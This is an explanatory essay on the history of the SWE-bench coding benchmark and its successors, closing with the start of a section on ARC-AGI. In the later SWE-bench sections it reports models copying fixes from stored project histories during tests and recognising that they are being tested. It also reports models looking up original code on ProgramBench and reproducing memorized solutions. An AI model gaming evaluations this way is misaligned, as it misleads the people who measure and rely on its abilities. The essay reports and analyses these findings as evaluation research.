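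Researchers had also been working for years to automate fault location, program repair and pull request review. The SWE-bench paper cites dozens of such projects, including a 2023 post from Google on large models for software development. In November 2023, a month after the paper came out, GitHub previewed Copilot Workspace, a tool meant to turn an issue into a plan and then into code changes. GitHub had very likely begun planning it before the benchmark was published.

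But few people seem to have expected success soon. When SWE-bench came out, some supportive colleagues told Yang it seemed impossible. In May 2024, his team still described using AI agents for software engineering as unexplored. Benchmark makers have a reason to stress how new their subject is, but the 2023 scores give the same impression. Some companies already wanted AI systems that could work on a whole repository, but the products they could sell mostly completed code.

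### Devin and the race for a higher score

SWE-bench got little attention for its first five months. In Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks* (2025), Yang says that people "didn't really touch it too much" after its release. The *Press* page on SWE-bench's website lists only one item from before April 2024.

Yang says the race began with Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition. About two weeks before Devin's launch, Walden Yan of Cognition emailed Yang to say the company had a good score. Wu (2024) announced the agent on 12 March in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* and reported that it resolved 13.86% of the issues. The previous best was 1.96%.

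An agent is a model that works in a loop: it takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. Devin could use a command line, a code editor and a web browser. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) says that Devin resolved 79 of 570 issues, a random quarter of the benchmark, with 45 minutes for each. Cognition removed later versions of the code and the link to the online repository so that Devin could not copy the original fix.

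Being able to run tests helped Devin solve, for example, a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Devin first added a line of code that the issue suggested, but the line used a variable that didn't exist yet. Devin ran a test, got an error and corrected the line. In the original experiment, Claude 2 had to write its patch without running any code. Cognition acknowledged that the two results were not strictly comparable.

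Within about three weeks, the benchmark's makers released their own agent. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argue in *SWE-agent* that models need different tools from people. A model has to process all the text on a screen, including irrelevant text that a programmer can ignore. They therefore gave the model a few simple commands for searching, reading and editing files. The file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time, and the editor rejected changes that introduced Python syntax errors.

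With these tools, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo resolved 286 of the 2,294 issues, or 12.47%. The same model had resolved 1.31% with the search program and a single attempt, so a better harness raised its score more than ninefold without further training. On SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 easier tasks, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent. Without the special editor, SWE-agent's score fell to 10.3%.

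Devin's lead over SWE-agent was too small to be meaningful. Devin was tested on 570 tasks, so its score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, as large as the difference between the two agents. The academic team behind SWE-agent had roughly matched a start-up that had raised $21 million, and the team published its code for others to build on.

Other teams soon improved on both results. By 5 August 2024, the best agents resolved 20% of the full benchmark and 43% of the Lite selection, according to OpenAI. Yang gives Cognition much of the credit for this race. The dates fit that account, since the paper had attracted little effort before the company showed that a much higher score was possible.

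### How OpenAI and Anthropic adopted it

OpenAI said it worked on SWE-bench for safety reasons. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, the company was measuring how well its models could act on their own. The ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy. If a benchmark made models look less capable than they were, OpenAI could underestimate the risk.

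OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a scikit-learn task in which a user had pointed out that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the corrected code to display a warning with the exact wording that programmers had settled on later, in a discussion the model couldn't see. A model could therefore solve the problem sensibly and still fail the test.

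OpenAI hired 93 software developers who knew Python to look for such faults. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, rating how clear the issue was and how fair the tests were on a scale from 0 (no problem) to 3. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either measure, or if it had another major fault.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and acknowledged that this was probably too strict, because one developer's objection was enough to remove a task. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, including as many as possible that would take a programmer more than an hour and picking the others at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 would take that long, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

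OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the Verified tasks, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set contained a larger share of quick fixes, which could explain some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is consistent with OpenAI having removed tasks that were nearly impossible to pass. Later audits found some faulty tests that the review had missed.

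A benchmark for monitoring risk can also help developers improve their products. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI calls SWE-bench Verified one of the "North Star" benchmarks for progress in coding. Her colleague Mia Glaese, whose teams include the one behind OpenAI's coding product, Codex, says benchmarks become popular when models get perhaps 20% of the tasks right, because people then have something to improve on. This may be why developers ignored SWE-bench when the best score was 2% and competed on it once agents had passed 10%.

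Anthropic featured its score on the Verified set when it launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The model resolved 49% of the tasks, beating the previous best of 45%. Latent Space's *The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Computer Use, and Building SOTA Agents* described the result as a win on OpenAI's turf.

Anthropic's *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explains how the company got this score. Its engineers started from SWE-agent's code and gave the model a short prompt, a command line and a file editor. They looked for ways the model might misuse these tools and rewrote the instructions to prevent them. For example, the model sometimes lost track of which folder it was in, so they required it to give every file's full path. Anthropic said it had put this work into tools for many kinds of task, and a customer's coding agent would benefit from it too.

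METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that Anthropic's models have held the highest score on SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), a compilation of Anthropic's published results, shows scores rising to 63.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then 80.9% with Claude Opus 4.5.

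Over the same period, elaborate harnesses became less important. In early 2024, researchers needed specially designed tools to reach 12%. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team reported a score of 65% with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python, according to the timeline on SWE-bench's website. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the models.

### Practice tasks in the benchmark's form

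SWE-bench came with some training material from the start. Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 other Python projects and used them to train SWE-Llama. The larger version of the model resolved 0.70% of the benchmark's issues. It could learn from the pairs what a finished fix looked like, but they didn't include a working copy of each project where it could try a change and run the tests.

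*R2E-Gym* (2025) names this as a gap in SWE-bench, and several teams set out to fill it:

| Training set | Date | Content | Best reported score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | 2,438 real tasks with working code and tests | 32.0% |
| SWE-smith | April 2025 | About 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, with faults that a program inserted | 40.2% |
| Scale-SWE | February 2026 | A large collection of tasks from real projects | 64.0% |

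The teams trained different models, so the scores don't show which training set is best.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the earliest of the three as the first training environment for software engineering agents. Like a SWE-bench task, each task consists of a description, a working copy of a Python project and unit tests. Training on these tasks raised scores on the Verified and Lite sets by up to 19 points. To reach 32.0%, the researchers also trained a second model, called a verifier, to choose the most promising of several attempts.

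Preparing a working copy of each project took a lot of labour, so SWE-bench's makers developed a less laborious method, in which a program damages a working project. For instance, the program might alter a function and keep the change as a practice task if some of the project's existing tests then fail. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters reached 40.2% after being trained on such tasks, a record for open models at the time. Earlier sets had at most a few thousand tasks from 11 or fewer repositories, according to the paper's abstract in Princeton RSE's *NeurIPS spotlight*.

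In *SWE-RL* (2025), Meta's researchers trained a Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning on the history of public GitHub projects, without running any code. The model read an issue and the relevant code, then proposed a change, and it earned a larger reward the more closely its change resembled the programmer's. This reward takes little computation to calculate, but it is low for a correct fix that looks different. *SWE-RL* describes the method as a response to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose success had drawn attention to reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming contests, so SWE-bench only partly explains the project.

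*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on the Scale-SWE tasks raised a small Qwen model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%. The researchers also trained one model on SWE-Gym and another on SWE-smith under the same conditions. The SWE-smith model scored slightly lower, even though SWE-smith has about 20 times as many tasks. The paper concludes that real faults are better training material than artificial ones. Comparing two datasets can't establish that in general, and the researchers were promoting their own collection of real tasks.

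These datasets are better evidence of the benchmark's influence than the scores. Demand for coding tools can explain why people wanted to train models on programming, but it doesn't explain why so many chose GitHub issues, Python projects and grading by existing unit tests. Companies also need software in other languages, and they care whether programmers can understand and maintain the code. The SWE-smith paper lists its focus on Python as a limitation.

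Part of SWE-bench's format would have appealed to developers anyway, because reinforcement learning needs many tasks that a program can grade, and GitHub has a huge supply of bugs, fixes and tests. Other researchers were also close to the same idea. Yang says that SWE-bench's grading method wasn't new in principle, since HumanEval and similar benchmarks had already used unit tests. He also mentions Commit0, a benchmark from about the same time in which models had to rewrite whole Python libraries and pass their existing tests.

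ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, may show an effect of this training. A model receives a working program without its source code and has to rebuild it in any programming language. Yang found that models strongly preferred Python, OpenAI's most of all, and he attributes this to the later stages of their training. The first task any model solved was an animation program written in another language, which GPT-5.5 rebuilt in Python. Practice on SWE-bench-style tasks could have encouraged this preference, but Python is also very common in public code and quick to write.

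Most of the published training sets come from universities and open-model projects. The leading laboratories can also buy practice environments from specialised companies. In the 2025 interview, Yang named Mercor as one company developing environments for coding and other work. The data company Snorkel AI says its interview series is about the tests that leading laboratories "hill-climb on", meaning they improve their models step by step against a score.

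A laboratory might buy coding environments with thousands of repair tasks to raise its SWE-bench score, to improve a product it already sells, or both, so the purchase alone would be ambiguous evidence of its aim. The contents of the order would be better evidence than its price. Tasks limited to the benchmark's 12 projects and their style of issue would suggest work on the score, while tasks in many languages, with reviews by experienced programmers, would fit customers' needs better.

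### Whether evaluations or customers drove the progress

One explanation for the progress in coding agents is that better evaluations drove it, and Devin's history gives this some support. SWE-bench let the little-known start-up behind Devin show that its agent was better than any before it, and gave rivals a score to beat. Yang and colleagues also tuned SWE-agent's tools on practice tasks from the benchmark, and Anthropic then built on their code. Without SWE-bench, these improvements would probably have come later or taken another form.

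But Cognition probably did not start building Devin just to do well on SWE-bench. Its launch post also showed Devin building websites, training a model and completing paid jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The company already had investors and a waiting list for customers. Cognition's technical report presents SWE-bench as a way to evaluate an agent meant to contribute to large codebases.

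Anthropic's customers had similar interests. When Anthropic launched the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it named Cognition and Replit among the businesses already trying the model's new ability to operate a computer. Both sell coding agents, so a model that worked better for them could bring Anthropic revenue directly. Contrary Research reports that in 2024 investors put $8.2 billion into companies developing autonomous software agents. Devin launched early that year, and its SWE-bench score may have helped attract some of this money, so the figure can't be treated as demand independent of SWE-bench.

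The two explanations are easier to tell apart where customers wanted something that SWE-bench didn't test. A benchmark task begins with a fixed description and ends when the agent submits its patch. In Latent Space's 2025 conversation with Yang, the interviewer, who was working part-time for Cognition, said that customers leave details out and want to exchange messages with the agent quickly as it works. He worried that evaluations were pushing the industry toward agents that work alone for longer and longer, which might be impressive without being useful. If he is right, evaluations did influence what developers worked on, but some of that work wasn't what customers needed.

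Cognition's 2025 review of Devin reports that companies were also using it to analyse data and test software, and that people still had to review its code because quality is hard to check automatically. *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, by a researcher who builds and evaluates agents, describes a growing gap between benchmark results and users' satisfaction. If developers had responded only to customers' needs, they would have had less reason to concentrate on isolated repairs in Python.

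SWE-bench therefore seems to have had most influence on which tasks developers chose. It led academic researchers and makers of open models to build agents and training sets for repairing whole repositories, at a time when the standard test still covered short functions. It also gave OpenAI and Anthropic a common score to compete on. But the companies already aimed to automate programming more broadly and had paying customers for it, and researchers were already developing similar tests. Without SWE-bench, coding agents would probably have arrived within months of when they did, though they might have been trained less on fixing Python issues and more on working with the people who reported them.

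## SWE-bench: what high scores did and did not show

By the end of 2025, the best models resolved about 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and each new model improved very little on the last. In the six months before February 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 percentage points lower than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5.

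On a test of 500 tasks, 0.1 percentage points is half a task, so a difference that small can appear only when a developer averages several runs. At a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The error is smaller when two models attempt the same tasks, but a 0.1-point difference is still far too small to show which model is better. Either models had nearly stopped improving at software repair, or skill alone could not solve most of the tasks they still failed.

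### OpenAI's audit of the Verified set

OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its 2025 model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model.

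In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail of the original fix that a good solution didn't need. In one task, the model has to change pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, so that it uses the types programmers write in their code. The hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests run.

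In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three faults in the same function. The task description covers only one of these faults, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven faulty tasks had various other problems.

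The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole set. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a strong model tended to fail, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had given a lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the whole set was faulty. They based it on 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, 14 of which they judged invalid. OpenAI had more reviewers and covered more tasks. Watkins also told Latent Space that faults are much easier to spot when reviewers can look at a capable agent's best attempt.

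If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that, which would explain the plateau. SWE-bench's original makers put the limit higher, at 87% to 95%, according to Latent Space.

### Solutions the models remembered

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. In its working, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had perhaps added such a setting around version 4.1, and it included the setting in its solution. This information apparently came from Django's published release notes.

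OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. Given a hint from one task's description, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and the exact condition that the programmers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the corrected line of code.

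These examples show that all three models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published selected transcripts and no count of affected tasks. A model may also recall a fix when questioned but not use it during the test. The Django case is better evidence because GPT-5.2 used what it remembered while working on the task. OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire a benchmark that Anthropic usually led, but it criticised its own model too, and it also trailed on the test it recommended instead.

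Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's makers, rejects the argument that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. He points out that scores start near zero, which they wouldn't if models had simply memorized the answers. This is a good argument against memorization explaining the whole rise. Claude 2 resolved only 2% of the original benchmark, even though its training data probably included many of the fixes, since half of the Verified tasks date from 2020 or earlier. But larger models may memorize more, and copies of the tasks spread as the benchmark became popular.

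The plateau also didn't last. Digital Applied (2026), in a comparison of mostly self-reported scores, lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. A score of 95% means solving 475 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had found 82 tasks faulty, which leaves 418, so Fable 5 must have solved at least 57 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the fixes or become good at guessing what the hidden tests required, or OpenAI's reviewers may have called too many tasks unfair. Unless the reviewers were badly wrong, much of the rise from 81% to 95% came from something other than getting better at repairing code.

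Glaese thinks benchmarks catch on when models score around 20%. Once models score very highly, she told Latent Space, further gains of 0.1% become nearly meaningless. By then, SWE-bench Verified was partly measuring whether an agent could guess the name of a function. She still considers the benchmark very valuable for its time and says it measured a real ability. She says it became popular partly because its tests run quickly and need no human judgement.

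### The replacement lasted five months

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified set and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced that it was switching its own dashboard to the new test, which it said has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. According to Hanks's *SWE-bench Pro*, the original programmers' fixes average about 107 lines across four files, compared with about 17 lines in METR's sample from the Verified set. OpenAI had also found fewer remembered solutions when it questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

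Developers soon cited the new score when launching models. Anthropic cited 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, and the Chinese company Z.AI claimed first place with GLM-5.1, according to Hyrax (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month. On the Verified set, the record had taken about 15 months to rise from 33.2% to 80.9%, or about 3 points a month.

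Developers could move this fast partly because preparing for SWE-bench had also prepared them for SWE-bench Pro. When Snowflake trained its small model on practice tasks in SWE-bench's form, the model gained 17.6 points on the Verified set and 13.3 on Pro, or 0.76 points on Pro for each point on Verified. The gain on Pro is also evidence of real skill, since Pro has larger tasks and more languages. Hanks attributes part of the rise in scores to causes other than better models.

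Faulty tasks were one reason to doubt the scores. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of all 731 public tasks, 286 of which an automatic filter had flagged for review. Software agents based on OpenAI's Codex product inspected each flagged task's project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately from that process. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

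Many of the broken tasks had the same faults as those in the Verified set, but some had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This matters for interpreting the 80.3%. Tests that demand too much lower a model's score, while tests that check too little raise it. The audit's figures give a rough minimum for how many broken tasks the best model solved:

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
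|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| All other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks solved at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks solved, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken mainly because tests check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Solved despite some other fault, at least | 26 | 36 |

Even if the model passed every task with weak tests, it also passed at least 26 to 36 others whose tests or descriptions the reviewers considered unfair for different reasons. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, which is a useful skill, or it may have memorized the answers.

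Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after discovering that some models had copied fixes from the projects' stored histories during the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents this shortcut by deleting everything recorded after the date of the issue and cutting off network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. But newer models may be more inclined to look for shortcuts. On its own benchmark of 50 tasks, Snorkel AI (2026) saw signs that Claude Fable 5 recognised the test in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Models that recognised the test also tended to search for an existing solution.

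### What maintainers thought of passing patches

Even a sound test only checks whether code behaves correctly. Maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches from AI models.

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the Verified set: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 tasks. The automatic grader had passed 265 of these patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

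The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. Reviewers differ and standards change, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 points lower on average than their scores from the automatic grader, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the automatic grader.

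The 68% figure comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR left out of its margins of error. Raising or lowering the figure by 7 points would change the 24-point gap by only about 4 points, so the main result would still hold.

The maintainers rejected many patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others that had passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. The score therefore counted some patches that didn't meet the benchmark's own standard of working code.

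The reasons for rejection also changed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Customers' needs can explain why Anthropic made that improvement, but the wish for a higher SWE-bench score can't, because SWE-bench gives no credit for code quality.

METR's study is much stronger evidence that acceptance rates were lower than benchmark scores than that the gap was widening. Acceptance rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, which would suggest, if it were certain, that developers were increasingly fitting models to the test. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

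The conditions also differed from ordinary work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a programmer can usually revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the models' patches to pass.

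### The skill in the Verified set

Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are as small as OpenAI's time estimates suggest. Brand and Denain report that the original fixes changed an average of 5 lines in tasks rated at under 15 minutes and 14 lines in those rated at 15 minutes to an hour. The estimates may be too low, since engineers METR hired took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four of the problems rated at under 15 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and it isn't clear how well the engineers knew the projects.

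The set also covers a narrow range of tasks and projects. Amazon classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as reorganisations of existing code. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and five projects account for over 80%. This is partly because the selection process favoured small, isolated bugs and left out the unclear requests that programmers deal with all the time.

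The harness continued to affect scores on the Verified set. A custom harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and GPT-4o scored 23% with one harness and 33.2% with another. After Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, models' scores improved significantly.

Brand and Denain nevertheless argued in June 2025 that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects without help. OpenAI has since found memorized solutions, so the claim would now also require good results on tasks that couldn't have been in a model's training data.

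### Results on newer tests

SWE-rebench is one source of such tasks, since its makers keep adding recent GitHub issues. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 52.9% of the January 2026 tasks, GPT-5.2 resolved 51.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 43.8%, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*. Both Claude models had scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks may be harder, so the drop can't show how much of the old scores came from memorization.

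The two Claude models were a tenth of a point apart on the Verified set and 9 points apart on the new tasks, so Anthropic may have made progress that the older benchmark could no longer measure. But the January set seems to have had only 48 tasks, judging by the five-attempt scores, which are all multiples of 1/48. A 9-point difference is about four tasks and could easily be luck.

Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark has 113 tasks in five languages. People wrote the problems and the tests, so no earlier pull request contains the answer. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%. Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE. The Machine Herald (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. Some of that drop must come from DeepSWE's difficulty,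 but a buyer who relied on the 39% would have overestimated the model.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from repairing existing code. It uses 200 programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. A model has to rebuild each one by reading its documentation and running the original, without internet access. Hidden tests, typically 770 per program, then compare the rebuilt program with the original.

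None of the nine models in the paper rebuilt a program completely. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. One wrong detail among hundreds is enough to fail, so a model that scored zero may still have built something useful. The models also tended to put everything in one large file with long functions, which people had rarely done in the original programs. The maintainers in METR's study had often objected to poor code quality too.

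When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, a panel of AI judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, usually by looking up the original code. The judges often disagreed, so the researchers kept the internet off. According to Snorkel AI, the ProgramBench team has since reported cheating even without internet access, which is a reason for some caution about later scores.

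Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had completely rebuilt one program within a week of the ProgramBench paper. The model came close on 13.5% of the programs, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. OpenAI had no time to train it for ProgramBench, so this was a gain on a fresh test. Lieret found GPT-5.5 significantly better than Claude Opus 4.7 on every measure when both used their "xhigh" reasoning setting. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.7 led by 87.6% to 82.6%, although Anthropic reported its own score and an outside firm measured GPT-5.5's. A 5-point lead in repairing Python projects therefore did not show which model was better at building whole programs.

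Developers and testers have also begun to measure qualities that SWE-bench does not. Cognition created the FrontierCode benchmark because existing tests kept rewarding code that wouldn't survive in a real project, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for code that agents have to keep extending lists GPT-6 Astra at 16% on the strictest measure and 69% on the core tasks alone.

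### How much of the rise was general skill

Most of the rise to about 80% probably came from real improvement at small repairs. GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious solutions account for 6.2 points of its score on the 500-task test. The full effect of memory was probably larger, since it may also have helped with some of the fair tasks. But it would have to be about four times those 6.2 points to explain half of the rise from 33% in August 2024 to 81%. Models that scored near 80% also resolved around half of SWE-rebench's recent tasks, whereas the best model in 2023 resolved 2% of the original benchmark.

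Gains beyond about 84% are much harder to attribute to better programming, because a model can exceed that score only by passing tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered unfair. Even the gains below that level reflected a skill specific to one kind of work. That skill carried over well to SWE-bench Pro, where a model also starts from a written description and needs only to pass hidden tests, but less well to judgements about code quality. The scores were also a poor guide to which model could design a program from scratch.

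## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: a benchmark made to redirect research

ARC-AGI asks programs to fill in small coloured grids, which customers don't need, whereas SWE-bench measured a skill that companies were already trying to sell. François Chollet, a Google researcher who had created the popular programming library Keras, designed ARC-AGI because he thought the field was working towards the wrong goal. He later helped to offer more than a million dollars in prizes to change that. There is good evidence that ARC-AGI redirected the research of people who entered its contests, but much less that it redirected the companies building the leading models.

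### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that AI researchers were measuring skill when they should have measured how efficiently a system acquires it. Developers can "buy" any level of skill at a given task, he writes, with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, which is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a chess program's skill isn't evidence of that ability because its programmers may have built the skill in or supplied millions of games to learn from.

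He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system has from the start, and experience is what it encounters while learning. Generalising is harder when new situations differ more from those the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs with the same priors reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled at it, but by this definition the program that needed ten rounds is far more intelligent.

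Chollet expected a good measure to change what people worked on. He calls goals and benchmarks "among the most potent drivers of scientific progress" and gives the ImageNet contest as an example. He also warns that contest winners often fit their programs so closely to a benchmark that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it.

### A worked puzzle

Chollet's own benchmark was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of 1,000 handmade puzzles. He later added AGI, for artificial general intelligence, to its name. Each puzzle usually has three demonstrations in which an unstated rule turns one grid into another. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

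The puzzle below is invented and smaller than most real ones. Language models usually receive the puzzles as numbers that stand for colours. Here, 0 is the black background, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test
input      output       input      output       input      output
3 3 0 0    6 6 0 0      3 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      0 1 0 0    ?
3 0 0 0    6 0 0 0      0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
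0 0 0 6    0 0 0 0      0 0 6 6    0 0 3 3      0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      0 0 6 6    0 0 3 3      4 4 4 0
```

The first demonstration fits several rules. Green could always turn magenta, or the upper shape could always survive. But in the second demonstration, magenta turns green and the lower shape survives. A rule that fits both is to keep the larger shape, give it the smaller shape's colour and erase the smaller shape. The answer to the test is therefore 1 1 1 0 in the bottom row and 0 everywhere else. A solver that had learned only what to do with colours 3 and 6 would fail.

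The puzzles require what psychologists call core knowledge, such as an understanding of objects, simple shapes and small numbers, which children have by about age four. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Less practised people do worse. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York University study in which the average online worker solved 77% of a public set.

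Chollet published 800 of the puzzles, half of them as easier training examples. ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmark, keeps 100 fully private for contests. It tests commercial models on another 100, which it calls semi-private because the models' owners could in principle record the puzzles.

### The declared aim of the ARC Prize

In June 2024, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. ARC Prize (2024) said in its announcement, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." The founders complained that leading companies had stopped publishing their methods and that large language models had drawn researchers away from other approaches. They wanted more people to work on AGI and share what they found.

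The contest's stated purpose on its website was to "redirect more AI research focus toward architectures that might lead toward" AGI, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*. The article also quotes Chollet as saying OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. In a later review of the year, ARC Prize repeated that it had launched the contest "to redirect the AI community towards AGI progress".

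In the announcement, the founders also said they were looking for "new architectures or algorithms that enable AI systems to learn at test time". They argued that making existing models larger would not produce this ability.

The contest rules supported the aim of redirecting research. To win the grand prize, a program had to solve 85% of the private puzzles within 12 hours, on modest hardware and without internet access, and its makers had to publish the code. A company couldn't win by submitting its usual commercial model. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the following year's contest as aimed at individual researchers and small teams.

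### What the contest entrants did

| Contest | Version | Teams | Papers | Winning score | Winner's main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | – | About 20% | Program search |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 47 | 53.5% | Test-time training |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 90 | 24.0% | Test-time training and generated puzzles |

The winner in 2020 used program search. The software had a stock of simple operations, such as finding the shapes in a grid, choosing the largest or changing a colour. It tried combinations of these until one reproduced every demonstration, then applied that one to the test grid. With 100 operations there are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible four-step programs, so the method could not find rules that needed many steps. No program based on deep learning scored above 1% that year.

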